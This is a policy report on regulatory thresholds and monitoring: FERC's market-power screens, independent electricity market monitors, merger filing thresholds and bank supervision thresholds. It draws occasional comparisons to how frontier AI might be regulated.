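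The utilities also objected, with good reason, that the test counted all of a seller's plants, including those needed to meet its own retail customers' demand, called native load. A utility that needs 9,000 MW for those customers can't sell the same power to someone else. Entergy also objected that a seller who failed had no chance to show that the result was wrong in its case.

FERC accepted both points. After further rounds of comments and a two-day conference, it replaced the Supply Margin Assessment on 14 April 2004 with two screens that are still in use. FERC had been able to introduce the 2001 test quickly because it was free to choose its own metric, but replacing the test took 29 months.

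### The pivotal supplier screen

The 2004 screens were officially temporary. After receiving more than 100 comments on its proposal, FERC made them permanent in *Market-Based Rates for Wholesale Sales of Electric Energy, Capacity and Ancillary Services* (2007), known as Order No. 697, which kept the basic framework of 2004. According to *Changes to the FERC's Market-Based Rates Requirements*, a note by the consultancy Brattle, this was the fourth time FERC had set its procedures for market prices.

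Both screens use uncommitted capacity, the capacity a seller has left after setting aside what it needs for native load, long-term sales and operating reserves (spare plant that keeps the grid reliable). The pivotal supplier screen covers the time of the area's annual peak demand. Let U be the seller's uncommitted capacity, R its rivals' uncommitted capacity, including possible imports, and W the wholesale demand. The seller passes if

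U < U + R − W

Subtracting U from both sides and rearranging gives R > W, so the seller passes if its rivals could meet the wholesale demand without it.

FERC estimates W by subtracting the average of the daily native-load peaks in the month of the area's annual peak from that annual peak. Suppose demand in the imaginary utility's area peaks at 9,900 MW in July, and the daily native-load peaks average 9,100 MW that month. W is then 800 MW. The utility has to keep 600 MW in reserve and has no long-term sales, so U is 10,000 − 600 − 9,100 = 300 MW. Its rivals have no retail customers and can offer 1,000 MW from inside the area and 1,000 MW from outside, so R is 2,000 MW. This is well above W, so the utility passes.

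### The market share screen

For the second screen, the seller calculates its share of the area's uncommitted capacity in each season. It also subtracts the capacity of plants closed for planned maintenance. The seller fails the screen if its share is 20% or more in any season. The table continues the example, with all capacities in megawatts.

| Season | Capacity after reserves | Planned outages | Average daily native-load peak | Utility's uncommitted capacity | Rivals' uncommitted capacity | Utility's share |
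|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 9,400 | 0 | 9,000 | 400 | 2,000 | 17% |
| Autumn | 9,400 | 1,200 | 7,400 | 800 | 1,800 | 31% |
| Winter | 9,400 | 300 | 8,650 | 450 | 2,000 | 18% |
| Spring | 9,400 | 1,400 | 7,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 36% |

The utility fails the market share screen in autumn and spring because its retail customers use less power then, which leaves it with more to sell, while maintenance reduces what its rivals can offer. Duke Energy, another large utility, argued that this screen was redundant because a seller that passes the pivotal supplier screen has no market power. FERC kept both because a seller without market power at the annual peak may dominate the market in seasons when demand is lower. A large share may also make it easier for a seller to coordinate prices with its rivals.

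FERC has used a 20% threshold since its hub-and-spoke test, and cites the Justice Department's 1984 merger guidelines to support it. Unlike a fixed compute threshold, a market-share threshold does not go out of date just because the market grows. FERC has, however, changed which capacity it counts. In 2004 a seller could subtract only the season's lowest daily native-load peak, but since 2007 it has subtracted the average daily peak. If the imaginary utility's lowest summer peak were 7,800 MW, its summer share would be 44% under the 2004 method instead of 17%, so changing which capacity counts can matter more than changing the threshold.

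### What happens after a failure

A seller that passes both screens is presumed to lack market power, although customers and competitors can submit evidence against this. A seller that fails either screen is presumed to have market power, but it can rebut the presumption, as a company can under the EU AI Act. *Market power analysis required*, section 35.37 of title 18 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets out both presumptions.

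After a failure, FERC opens an investigation and sets a date from which customers may be owed refunds. When AEP failed the market share screen in one of its areas, FERC limited the investigation and any refunds to that area. The seller then has three main options:

- submit a fuller study called the delivered price test
- propose its own remedy, such as handing control of some plants to another company
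- accept prices based on its costs

FERC's standard cost-based price for sales of up to a week is the extra cost of producing the power plus 10%. For longer sales, the seller can also recover a share of its plants' fixed costs.

Southern wanted to make the screens voluntary and use the delivered price test as the standard test, since it is more accurate. FERC refused because the delivered price test is complex and sometimes leads to a long hearing, during which customers could pay inflated prices with no right to a refund. A seller can still go straight to the delivered price test, but it must first concede that it failed the screens, so that FERC can set a refund date.

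### The delivered price test

The delivered price test accounts for cost. Some of the capacity counted in the screens comes from plants that are too expensive to run when prices are low, and these plants do not restrain anyone else's prices. The delivered price test counts only capacity that could deliver power to the market at a competitive price, which FERC calls economic capacity. Available economic capacity is what remains after subtracting the capacity needed for native load.

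The seller repeats the calculation for ten combinations of season and demand, from quiet hours in winter to the highest summer peak. For each one it reports whether it is pivotal, its market share, and the market's concentration. The measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of every seller's squared percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Five sellers with 20% each give 5 × 20² = 2,000, and a single monopolist gives 10,000. According to FERC, a seller shows that it lacks market power if, in all ten conditions,

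- it is not pivotal
- its market share is below 20%
- the HHI is below 2,500.

Others can still defeat that showing with compelling evidence. A seller that exceeds a limit may still persuade FERC that it has little market power. For example, a seller with a share above 20% could point to an HHI under 1,000. FERC reaffirmed the 20% and 2,500 figures in 2008, when it reconsidered parts of Order No. 697.

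The imaginary utility had 1,000 MW of uncommitted capacity in spring. Suppose that in quiet spring hours 700 MW is too expensive to compete, leaving the utility with 300 MW, and that five rivals each have 300 MW of competitive capacity. Each of the six sellers then has a 16.7% share, and the HHI is about 1,667. The utility is within both limits in those hours, although it failed the spring screen.

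The result depends heavily on whether the calculation subtracts native load, the power the utility needs to serve its own retail customers. If the utility has 6,000 MW of low-cost plants and nothing is subtracted, its share is 80%. FERC requires the calculation both ways and weighs the two results. It says subtracting native load may be more accurate where utilities still serve many retail customers. Weighing both results is reasonable, but it makes the outcome harder to predict than the published limits suggest.

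### False alarms

Utilities complained that the market share screen caught nearly all of them in their home areas. Duke said it knew of no credible evidence that these utilities had used market power. Some companies wanted to raise the threshold to 35%. FERC replied that its purpose was to prevent the use of market power, so it did not need to wait for an offence. It also argued that sellers can gain market power at smaller shares in electricity than in other markets, because demand responds little to price.

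Duke and Southern proposed comparing rivals' spare supply with the wholesale demand that is open to competition. Supporters would consider a market competitive if that supply is at least twice the demand. The imaginary utility's rivals have 2,000 MW for 800 MW of demand, or 2.5 times as much, so the utility would pass. FERC rejected the idea because it largely repeats the pivotal supplier screen and ignores whether the rivals' power is affordable. The test would also have missed the utility's large market shares in spring and autumn.

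Between April 2004 and June 2007, two sellers lost their permission to charge market prices, 13 gave it up, and six satisfied FERC with the delivered price test. For at least those six, failing the screen was probably a false alarm. The 13 are harder to interpret, since a seller may give up market prices because it has market power or because the fuller test costs too much. FERC said that sellers who accepted price controls tended to have market shares that suggested dominance, but that is weak evidence against critics who doubted that market share shows dominance.

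### Sellers that pass and can still move prices

Other critics thought the screens were too lenient. They cited a federal appeals court's finding that even sellers with fairly small shares had enough market power to distort California's electricity market in 2000 and 2001. A group of utilities that depend on other companies' transmission lines asked FERC to lower the threshold to 15%. They and others also pointed out that FERC had borrowed its HHI limit of 2,500 from an oil pipeline test that combined it with a 15% share.

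FERC replied that nobody had shown why 15% would work better. It added that since April 2004 it had not seen a case in which the HHI was over 2,500 and the seller's share was between 15% and 20%. But a seller with a share in that range normally passes the market share screen and, unless it fails the other screen, never has to submit the fuller test that would reveal the HHI. FERC therefore had little chance to see such cases. Compute thresholds for AI likewise make it hard for regulators to see the cases they miss.

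A group of state attorneys general and consumer advocates made the more basic objection that FERC had never systematically compared its test results with independent measurements of market power, so it could not know how accurate the tests were. They also said that even the delivered price test could not detect sellers' bidding strategies. FERC answered that studying bids in advance would not show whether a seller could change prices, and that it already used actual sales data in its reviews and monitoring. Sales data can expose individual mistakes, but FERC did not cite any study of how often its tests are wrong.

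### Keeping the information current

A seller prepares both screens from the most recent 12 months of data and is not allowed to adjust the data for expected changes. FERC prefers past data because it is more objective and harder to manipulate than a forecast. However, the market may have changed since the period the data covers.

Larger sellers must therefore submit a new analysis every three years. Just before the next one is due, the oldest data in the last one is about four years old. Smaller sellers are exempt from these regular updates. Electricity Forum's *FERC's New Market-Based Rate Reforms Prevent Exercise Of Market Power* describes them as companies that control no more than 500 MW in a region, own almost no transmission lines and have no link to a utility with a franchise there.

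FERC's *Commission's New Market-Based Rate Reforms Prevent Exercise of Market Power* confirms that sellers in both groups must report relevant changes in their circumstances between reviews. All sellers also file details of their contracts and sales every quarter. FERC can demand a new analysis at any time and withdraw a seller's permission to charge market prices if the seller has gained market power. FERC also has a legal reason to collect this information, because it holds that an initial finding of no market power satisfies the Act's filing requirements only when combined with quarterly reports and effective oversight.

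These reports only partly address the criticism that the screens miss hourly conditions. A seller with a modest seasonal share may be essential for a few hours when several plants break down. Some critics wanted FERC to run the pivotal supplier screen every month, since a seller can be pivotal outside the annual peak. FERC called this too burdensome, and unnecessary because such a seller would probably fail the market share screen and others could submit evidence against the seller. A monthly screen would also have missed brief shortages.

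In much of the country, independent organisations run regional electricity markets and the transmission grid. Market monitors there can test sellers' offers in real time and limit their prices when competition is weak. FERC has changed its position on whether sellers in these markets must also pass its own tests. It exempted their sales from the Supply Margin Assessment in 2001 but withdrew the exemption in 2004.

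FERC reduced the requirement again in Order No. 861, *Refinements to Horizontal Market Power Analysis for Sellers in Certain Regional Transmission* (2019). For markets where FERC has approved both the monitoring and the methods for limiting prices, sellers can now state that they rely on those protections instead of submitting the two screens. The change covers energy, the smaller services that keep the grid stable, and capacity, which is a commitment to have plants available when needed.

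The relief is narrower in California's organised market and in the Southwest Power Pool, which covers part of the central United States. FERC noted that neither had an approved capacity market with its own monitoring and price limits. Sellers there must still submit the screens if they want to sell capacity at market prices. FERC removed its older test only where a more frequent one covered the same product.

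The eCFR, current to 13 August 2026, lists no amendment to section 35.37 after July 2019, so the published screens did not change in 2025 or the first part of 2026. FERC can still adjust how it weighs the evidence in individual cases.

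## Electricity market monitors: continuous testing by an independent body

FERC lets many sellers in organised regional markets skip its published screens because those markets test sellers' offers during trading. In each region, a market operator collects offers from power plants and accepts the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading the transmission lines. The most expensive offer it needs usually sets the price for everyone at that location, so a large seller can gain by overpricing one plant or holding it back. A market monitor looks for this behaviour by continuously collecting the market's data and testing conduct against set screens. It reports its findings and refers problems to FERC.

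California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001 showed how much damage sellers can do between periodic reviews. In December 2000 the average wholesale price was more than ten times its level a year earlier. Blackouts followed, and the state's largest utility went bankrupt. Drought, expensive gas and badly designed market rules contributed, but sellers also withheld power and exploited the rules. California already had monitors, who could report on high prices but had little power to stop them.

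### What Order No. 719 requires

FERC had required monitors since the first organised markets opened, but it set out their duties in policy statements and orders to individual operators. A FERC presentation published by CEER (2008), the association of European energy regulators, explains that Order No. 719 turned these policies into binding regulation. The order, FERC's *Wholesale Competition in Regions With Organized Electric Markets* (2008), gives every monitor three core functions:

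- review existing and proposed market rules and recommend changes
- report on the market's performance every quarter, with a fuller report each year
- notify FERC's enforcement staff of conduct that may need investigation, including conduct by the market operator itself

A monitor must refer a suspected violation to FERC as soon as it has enough credible information to justify an investigation, even if it has not proved the violation. The referral is confidential, and the monitor must then stop investigating unless FERC asks it to continue. It must also refer flaws in the market's design that a rule change could fix, even if nobody has broken a rule. FERC does not expect the monitor to formally evaluate each of the thousands of market rules, since the monitor's job is "monitoring, not auditing".

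The operator must give its monitor enough staff and money, as well as complete access to its market databases. The monitor keeps exclusive control of any data it creates. It reports to the operator's board, excluding any managers who sit on it. The operator may ask to comment on a draft report but may not alter it or dictate its conclusions. Monitors and their employees may not trade in the market, work for a participant or hold a material financial interest in one.

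Order No. 719 also has a useful rule on secrecy. If publicizing a loophole would help sellers exploit it, the monitor reports it only to FERC and the operator and explains why others shouldn't be told yet. FERC expects the monitor to tell everyone else once the danger has passed. Executive Order 14409 classifies its AI benchmark for a similar reason but has no comparable rule for releasing information later.

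Commenters disagreed most about mitigation, which means capping or replacing a seller's offer. FERC had proposed to take mitigation away from monitors because a monitor that changes prices must later judge a market it has influenced. Opponents replied that the operator's staff had designed the market and might not want to find fault with it. New England's operator added that sellers keep looking for profitable ways around mechanical tests, and that a skilled monitor with some discretion deters them.

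FERC's compromise lets a monitor calculate the cost figures that the operator uses to cap offers, and lets it correct payments afterwards. The monitor can change offers before they affect the price only if the market has a second, external monitor to check its work. Commissioner Suedeen Kelly dissented on this point, calling the restriction "an answer in search of a problem" because monitors had been doing the job competently for years.

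### The dispute over PJM's monitor

PJM runs the electricity market for 13 states and the District of Columbia. In 2007 its monitor, Joseph Bowring, was a PJM employee. According to Knowledge Problem's *PJM Market Monitor Reports Interference from Management*, PJM was the only regional market in the country without an external monitor or outside adviser. At a FERC conference that April, Bowring said that PJM's managers expected him to obey orders like any other employee. Consumer advocates and state regulators then filed complaints against PJM.

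Bowring alleged that a senior manager had ordered him to remove a section of his annual report. The section concluded that the market for regulation, a service that keeps the grid's frequency stable, was not structurally competitive. He also objected to the transfer of two of his staff and to a plan to put another department in charge of his database. PJM had refused to let him carry out an analysis that New Jersey's regulator had requested.

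FERC reviewed more than 2,700 pages of documents, and its *Order on Offer of Settlement and Complaints* (2007) found that PJM had not violated its tariff, the FERC-approved rulebook that governs the market. Bowring himself had declined to say that PJM had violated it. He had kept the disputed analysis in his report but replaced its conclusion with a promise to make a recommendation later. His full-time staff had fallen from 15 to 13, but he agreed that the unit was still meeting its obligations. FERC nevertheless found "significant tension" that could compromise his work, and said he should report only to the board.

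PJM's tariff required "adequate" resources and cooperation for the monitor, so managers could put considerable pressure on it without violating the tariff. The parties negotiated more specific protections, which FERC's *Order Approving Uncontested Settlement and Denying Rehearing* (2008) accepted in March of that year. Bowring formed a separate company, Monitoring Analytics, and received a six-year contract. Under the settlement, nobody may preview, alter or delay the monitor's conclusions. PJM's board can end the contract early only if FERC agrees that termination is justified and approves a process for choosing a successor. PJM's customers fund the monitor through a separate charge, initially about $9.3 million a year.

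Order No. 719, issued seven months later, did not extend all these protections to other regions. It lets operators ask for drafts, which PJM's settlement forbids, and does not require FERC's approval to dismiss a monitor. FERC reasoned that the settlement was a bargain specific to one region. RTO Insider reported that FERC later found "inappropriate" involvement by executives at another operator, the Southwest Power Pool, in overseeing their monitor. The trade publication's *Order 719* article attributes this involvement partly to the order's compromises.

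Disputes continued even under PJM's stronger arrangement. Law360's *PJM Watchdog Challenges FERC's Meeting Roadblock* reports that Monitoring Analytics asked a federal appeals court to review a FERC order in a dispute over meetings. Still, the settlement removed the most direct ways for PJM's managers to influence the monitor's findings. The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organisations would need similar protection, because the developers they assess would hire them.

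### The three pivotal supplier test

PJM tests whether a few sellers together could control the supply the market needs. This matters most when a transmission line is full and only plants on the far side of it can meet extra demand there. The test removes the supply of the two largest sellers and of the seller being tested, then divides what is left by demand:

score = (total supply − largest − second largest − tested seller) / demand

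A seller fails if its score is below 1, because the market could not meet demand without the three sellers removed in the test. Suppose five sellers can provide 40, 30, 20, 15 and 10 MW, a total of 115 MW, and demand is 50 MW. Testing the third seller means removing its supply and that of the two largest, which leaves 115 − 40 − 30 − 20 = 25 MW and gives a score of 25/50 = 0.5. The third seller fails, and so do the two largest, which PJM tests together with it. The table repeats the calculation for the smaller sellers and for a quieter hour with 32 MW of demand.

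| Seller tested | Supply left (MW) | Score at 50 MW of demand | Score at 32 MW of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 25 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 15 MW | 30 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 10 MW | 35 | 0.70 | 1.09 |

All five sellers fail at 50 MW. In the quieter hour the smallest one passes, although its plants have not changed.

The test is strict. If the largest seller in the example withdrew all its supply, the others could still provide 75 MW for 50 MW of demand, so no single seller is pivotal. PJM's test is based on the assumption that sellers who meet in the same auction every day can learn to raise prices together without an explicit agreement, so it will flag some sellers who would have competed anyway.

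Such a false alarm costs the seller little if the cap is accurate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Denies PJM's Effort to Limit Authority of its Independent Market Monitor* (2019) explains that PJM limits the offer to the plant's marginal cost, the extra cost of producing the power. A competitive seller would have offered about that much anyway, and it still receives the market price if that is higher. But if the cost estimate is too low, the plant may run at a loss. PJM's rules specify how to calculate costs. FERC has ruled that it and its judges should settle disputes between PJM and the monitor over penalties for sellers.

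### Conduct and impact in New York and New England

In New York and New England, the grid operator examines the offer itself. Each plant has a reference level, an estimate of what it would offer under competition, based on its past accepted offers or its costs. The conduct test checks whether an offer exceeds the reference level by more than a set amount. The impact test calculates the market price with the actual offer and again with the reference level. The operator replaces the offer only if it fails both tests.

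| Area | Conduct: offer above reference level | Impact: increase in market price |
|---|---|---|
| New York, general | 300% or $100 per MWh, whichever is lower | 200% or $100 per MWh, whichever is lower |
| New England, general | 300% or $100 per MWh, whichever is lower | 200% or $100 per MWh, whichever is lower |
| New England, constrained areas | 50% or $25 per MWh, whichever is lower | 50% or $25 per MWh, whichever is lower |
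| New York, constrained areas | Set by formula | Set by formula |

A megawatt-hour (MWh) is one megawatt supplied for an hour. Under New York's general thresholds, a plant with a reference level of $30/MWh can offer up to $120/MWh without failing the conduct test, because its offer can exceed this competitive estimate by 300%, or $90. PJM would cap a seller with market power at a much lower level, but New York's approach interferes less with sellers whose offers do not affect the price and allows for errors in the reference level.

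Such generous limits would be dangerous in a constrained area, where transmission limits often leave buyers with few alternatives. New York therefore calculates a separate threshold for those areas in the real-time market:

T = 0.02 × P × 8,760 / H

T is the permitted increase in dollars per MWh, P is the area's average price over the previous 12 months, and H is the number of constrained hours in that period. A year has 8,760 hours. If the result is higher than the general threshold, the general threshold applies.

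With an average price of $50 and 500 constrained hours, the threshold T is 0.02 × 50 × 8,760 / 500 = $17.52. Suppose a plant has a reference level of $40 and offers $60. The $20 difference exceeds the threshold, so the offer fails the conduct test. The software calculates that the market price would be $62 with this offer and $43 with the reference level. This $19 increase also exceeds the threshold, so the operator replaces the offer with $40. If the price had risen by only $15, the $60 offer would have stood.

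With 1,000 constrained hours the threshold falls to $8.76, and with 2,000 it falls to $4.38. The formula limits the total effect over a year, so a seller with more opportunities to raise the price is allowed a smaller increase each time. If sellers raised the price by exactly T in every constrained hour, they would add T × H = 0.02 × P × 8,760 over the year, which would raise the year's average price by 2%.

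New York's operator can lower the threshold as constraints become more common, without asking FERC to approve each new number. FERC approves the formula, including its 2% figure, which is a policy choice about how much overpricing to tolerate. But the threshold lags behind sudden changes. If a line fails after a year with only 100 constrained hours, the threshold starts at up to $87.60, even if the area is now constrained every day.

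The tests run automatically. In the real-time market, NYISO, New York's operator, keeps an automated cap in place for the whole of any hour in which it is needed. It can also delay publishing the next day's schedule until the automated procedures finish. NYISO's *Market Administration and Control Area Services Tariff* lets it ask FERC for permission to mitigate harmful conduct that the standard measures do not cover. The request must describe the conduct, propose a remedy and address the monitor's recommendation.

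### Where mitigation falls short

Monitoring Analytics sent its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) to FERC, state regulators and PJM's managers at the same time, as the settlement requires. According to MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not*, Bowring concluded that the energy market produced competitive results in 2025 but that the auctions for capacity in future years did not.

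Offer caps have historically affected only a small share of generating hours in PJM's energy market. Failures of the three pivotal supplier test are much more widespread in the capacity market. PJM's *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Report* says that the region as a whole failed the test, so PJM used the lower of the seller's offer and its approved cap for every existing plant. When every seller fails, the test still triggers the caps, but it can't show which sellers have more market power than others.

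The caps did not prevent record prices in that July 2024 auction. PJM had changed how it measures a plant's availability, from a metric based on breakdowns to one based on the plant's expected contribution when the grid is short of power. Utility Dive reported the monitor's estimate that this change alone raised the auction's revenue by about $4.4 billion, or nearly 50%. Caps on offers could not correct that increase, because it came from PJM's own definition of supply.

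PJM (2024) disputed the analysis, arguing that the auction would have reached the maximum price across the whole region if PJM had adopted the market changes the monitor had recommended less than a year earlier. The monitor also wanted to count plants that PJM pays to stay open for reliability past their planned retirement. PJM replied that counting them could push prices down just when the region needed new plants. An independent monitor can still be wrong about such questions, but FERC and the states could compare the two arguments because both sides published their reasoning.

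High demand can also raise prices. According to Utility Dive (2026), the monitor calculated that existing and forecast data centres had added $29.4 billion to revenues across PJM's last four capacity auctions. Testing sellers for market power can help stop them from exploiting this shortage of generating capacity, but it does not add capacity.

The monitor has also long complained about how PJM applies caps in the energy market. A seller can submit one offer based on cost and another based on price, with different operating conditions, such as the minimum number of hours the plant must stay on. PJM's software may select the offer that looks cheaper overall, even if it includes a mark-up. A seller can therefore fail the test and still keep some of its market power.

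### Central data collection in the EU

The EU relies more on monitoring trades than on capping offers. Its 2011 Regulation on Wholesale Energy Market Integrity and Transparency (REMIT) bans insider trading and market manipulation in electricity and gas. Since 2015, market participants have reported their trades and orders in standard formats to the EU's energy agency, ACER. The agency searches this data for suspicious patterns and alerts national regulators, who can investigate and impose penalties. A 2024 reform gave ACER the power to investigate some cross-border cases itself.

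Collecting data centrally can reveal a scheme that spans several countries or exchanges, which a monitor with data from only one region might miss. But an American monitor knows more about each plant's costs and the local transmission limits. REMIT is also mostly enforced after the trade, so buyers may pay a manipulated price long before a regulator proves the manipulation.

The United States has since added some central surveillance of its own. FERC's Order No. 760, *Enhancement of Electricity Market Surveillance and Analysis through Ongoing Electronic Delivery* (2012), required every regional market operator to send FERC market data electronically on a continuing basis. FERC can now look for problems itself as well as wait for a monitor's referral.

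### What frontier AI lacks

Power markets continuously produce standard data because the operator needs every plant's offers, stated in the same units, to run the grid. A seller cannot participate without supplying them. AI developers, by contrast, release models at irregular intervals and test them with different tools, time limits and budgets. A government could require common tests and regular reports on incidents and computing use, but AI companies can operate without a central body that sees their activity, so someone would have to build the reporting system and check that companies had not left anything out.

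An AI equivalent of the competitive benchmark is harder to find. A monitor can estimate what a gas plant should offer from its fuel price and efficiency. The estimate may be wrong by a few dollars, but people broadly agree on what it is meant to measure. Nobody has a comparable formula for how much hacking ability is safe to release. The safe level depends on who gets access, how well defenders have prepared and how much risk the public will accept. New York's formula works because officials can convert a policy choice, a 2% increase in the annual price, into dollars per MWh, whereas there is no accepted way to convert a tolerable risk of catastrophe into a benchmark score.

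Market operators can also act within the hour, under rules known in advance. They replace an offer briefly, and if they make a mistake, they can often correct the payments later. A developer that hosts its own model can also restrict access quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but the government had published no criteria for that shutdown. Nobody can restrict access this way to a model whose weights are already public.

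AI regulators could adopt the legal protections for monitors sooner than the hourly tests, because access to data, control over reports and protection against dismissal do not depend on a price or a five-minute auction. A monitor with these powers could examine models that companies use internally and report weaknesses in the official tests, even if people disputed its judgement of what counts as dangerous.

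## Merger and bank thresholds: indexing, ranking and legislative revision

New York's electricity market recalculates one of its thresholds from a formula, so nobody has to approve each new figure. US merger law works in a similar way. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait while officials decide whether to investigate. In 2000, Congress set the minimum deal size at $50 million. Since 2005 the FTC has had to index that figure, adjusting it every year for growth in gross national product (GNP), the total income of a country's residents.

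### Indexing the merger threshold

The first two adjustments raised the filing threshold to $53.1 million and then, in February 2006, to $56.7 million, according to Mondaq's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Amendments Second Indexing of Filing Thresholds*. The Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) set it at $133.9 million from 17 February 2026. The threshold has grown by about 4.6% a year. The notice is two pages long, and the FTC has no discretion over the figure.

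Small yearly changes to the minimum avoid sudden drops in the number of reported deals. Before indexing, the minimum stayed at $15 million until Congress raised it all at once. Companies reported 2,376 deals in fiscal year 2001, about 52% fewer than the year before, and the FTC and Department of Justice (2002) attributed most of the fall to the new law. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* notes that the law also removed a test based on the percentage of shares acquired, so the higher minimum was not the only cause.

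Congress chose to index the threshold to GNP, which rises with both prices and real economic growth, so the threshold keeps its size relative to the economy. If Congress had used consumer prices instead, the 2026 threshold would be about $88 million, and companies would have to report many deals that they can now complete without reporting. The FTC's notice uses both indices, GNP for the thresholds and consumer prices for the filing fees.

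A compute threshold would be much harder to index. Government statisticians calculate GNP by a settled method, but estimates of AI training efficiency differ widely. It is also unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall.

### What the index cannot detect

Indexing keeps the threshold current, but it cannot show whether deal size still identifies the harmful mergers. Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) found that after the threshold jumped in 2001, investigations of newly exempt deals fell to almost zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) objected that his data could not show whether the additional mergers hurt anyone.

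*How to Get Away with Merger*, a later study by Wollmann, answers that objection for the dialysis industry. Patients need dialysis several times a week, so they use a clinic near home. A local market may consist of two clinics worth $3 million to $5 million each, and if one buys the other, competition there ends. Companies had to report the acquisition of only about half of the roughly 4,000 clinics that changed owners between 1996 and 2017.

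When a reported acquisition would have created a highly concentrated local market, the FTC forced the buyer to sell the clinic in up to about 90% of cases. For acquisitions exempt from reporting, the rate stayed close to zero, even when the deal created a monopoly. After exempt deals that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86%, and their hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64%. Wollmann estimates that reviewing every dialysis merger would have brought benefits of about $2.1 billion and cost the government $10 million. That comparison leaves out the companies' compliance costs, but moderate costs would not close so large a gap. Dialysis is also unusual because Medicare sets most of its prices.

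No plausible index would have caught these deals, since a single clinic was worth less than even the old $15 million threshold. Market share would be a better metric, as it is for electricity sellers, but officials first have to decide which clinics compete with each other. Companies know the price of a deal without this analysis.

Companies also adjust to the threshold. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart found an unusual number of deals priced just below the threshold between 2001 and 2019. The cluster moved with the threshold as it was indexed each year. It did not appear in hotel and real estate deals, which are always exempt, so it probably reflects avoidance. Buyers kept the price down by offering sellers other benefits, such as jobs after the deal or later payments tied to performance.

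Deals close to the threshold can be worth examining. According to *Stealth Mergers* (2024), US agencies investigated about 8.4% of the deals reported in 2020 that were no more than $50 million above the threshold, compared with 10.3% of all reported deals. Nobody knows the rate just below the threshold, but there is little reason to expect it to drop to zero.

In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission published a study of 616 unreported acquisitions that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made between 2010 and 2019. Ninety-four were above the size threshold for reporting but were exempt for other reasons. Counting debts that the buyer took over would have put three more above the threshold, and counting deferred pay to founders and key employees would have added another nine. These changes would have brought in few deals because 65% were worth less than $25 million.

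Some very large deals go unreported because they are not legally acquisitions. In December 2025 the chip company Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a smaller chip designer, and hired its chief executive and core engineers. The price was about 150 times the threshold, but the companies did not file because the FTC's staff do not treat a non-exclusive licence as an asset. Mondaq's *When Is A Transaction That Avoids HSR A Transaction For Avoidance?* explains that the FTC can disregard a structure that companies adopt to avoid reporting, but has rarely done so. Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With “acqui-hiring” In The Tech Sector* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has since said the agency is looking closely at such deals and may issue guidance.

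### The $50 billion bank threshold

Congress set its main threshold for bank supervision as a fixed dollar amount and didn't index it. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, applied stricter rules to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The rules included stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession, and requirements that banks hold assets they can quickly turn into cash. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, decide which rules to keep for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion.

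The US economy had grown by about 37% in dollar terms since 2010, so indexing would have raised the threshold to only about $69 billion. Legislators raised it further because they had decided that medium-sized banks did not need such strict rules.

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, well below the new threshold but far above the old one, even if the old one had been indexed. An inspector general's report, quoted by beSpacific, estimated that the failure cost the deposit insurance fund $16.1 billion.

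The Federal Reserve (2023) published its own review seven weeks later. Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" but also blamed the Federal Reserve, whose supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. He argued that the looser rules adopted after the 2018 law and a less assertive approach to supervision had made the supervisors' job harder. The review estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022, which would have forced it to act sooner.

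American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* disputes the blame placed on the 2018 law and points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases, which reduced the value of the bank's bonds. Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's former post, believes that flawed assessments of the collapse have led regulators to pursue less valuable work, according to Jarvis (2026) in *Fed's Bowman Says Regulators Must Focus On Material Risks*.

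The strongest evidence that supervision failed is that SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed, three times the average for similar banks (Reg Report, *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). With a lower threshold, supervisors would have learned little that they did not already know. A preliminary independent review by Starling Advisory Group also found faults in how the Federal Reserve organises supervision. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) reports Bowman's account of the review, which was that too many committees delayed decisions and made it unclear who was responsible.

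But the threshold also matters because it determines which rules apply without a supervisor's insistence. An automatic liquidity requirement would have been most useful at a bank whose supervisors were slow to act. The stress tests might have helped less, since the Federal Reserve's main scenarios in those years assumed falling interest rates, while the bank's losses came from rising ones. The liquidity estimate makes it hard to conclude that the 2018 revision played no part in the bank's failure, though it can't show that the old rules would have saved the bank.

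Total assets were also a poor metric for this bank. Barr singled out its dependence on uninsured deposits, which customers tend to withdraw at the first sign of trouble, and its exposure to interest rates. A bank of the same size with mostly insured deposits would have been much safer. The 2019 rules that implemented the new law included some other risk indicators, but not the share of uninsured deposits.

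### Plans to index bank thresholds

The Federal Reserve is now trying to make its thresholds more automatic. When it and two other agencies set the current ones in 2019, they promised to review them periodically, as the *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026) points out. By late 2026 the main thresholds were still unchanged. The promise had no deadline, a weakness shared by the European Commission's duty to update its compute threshold "when necessary". In November 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, adopted a rule to adjust and index some of its thresholds.

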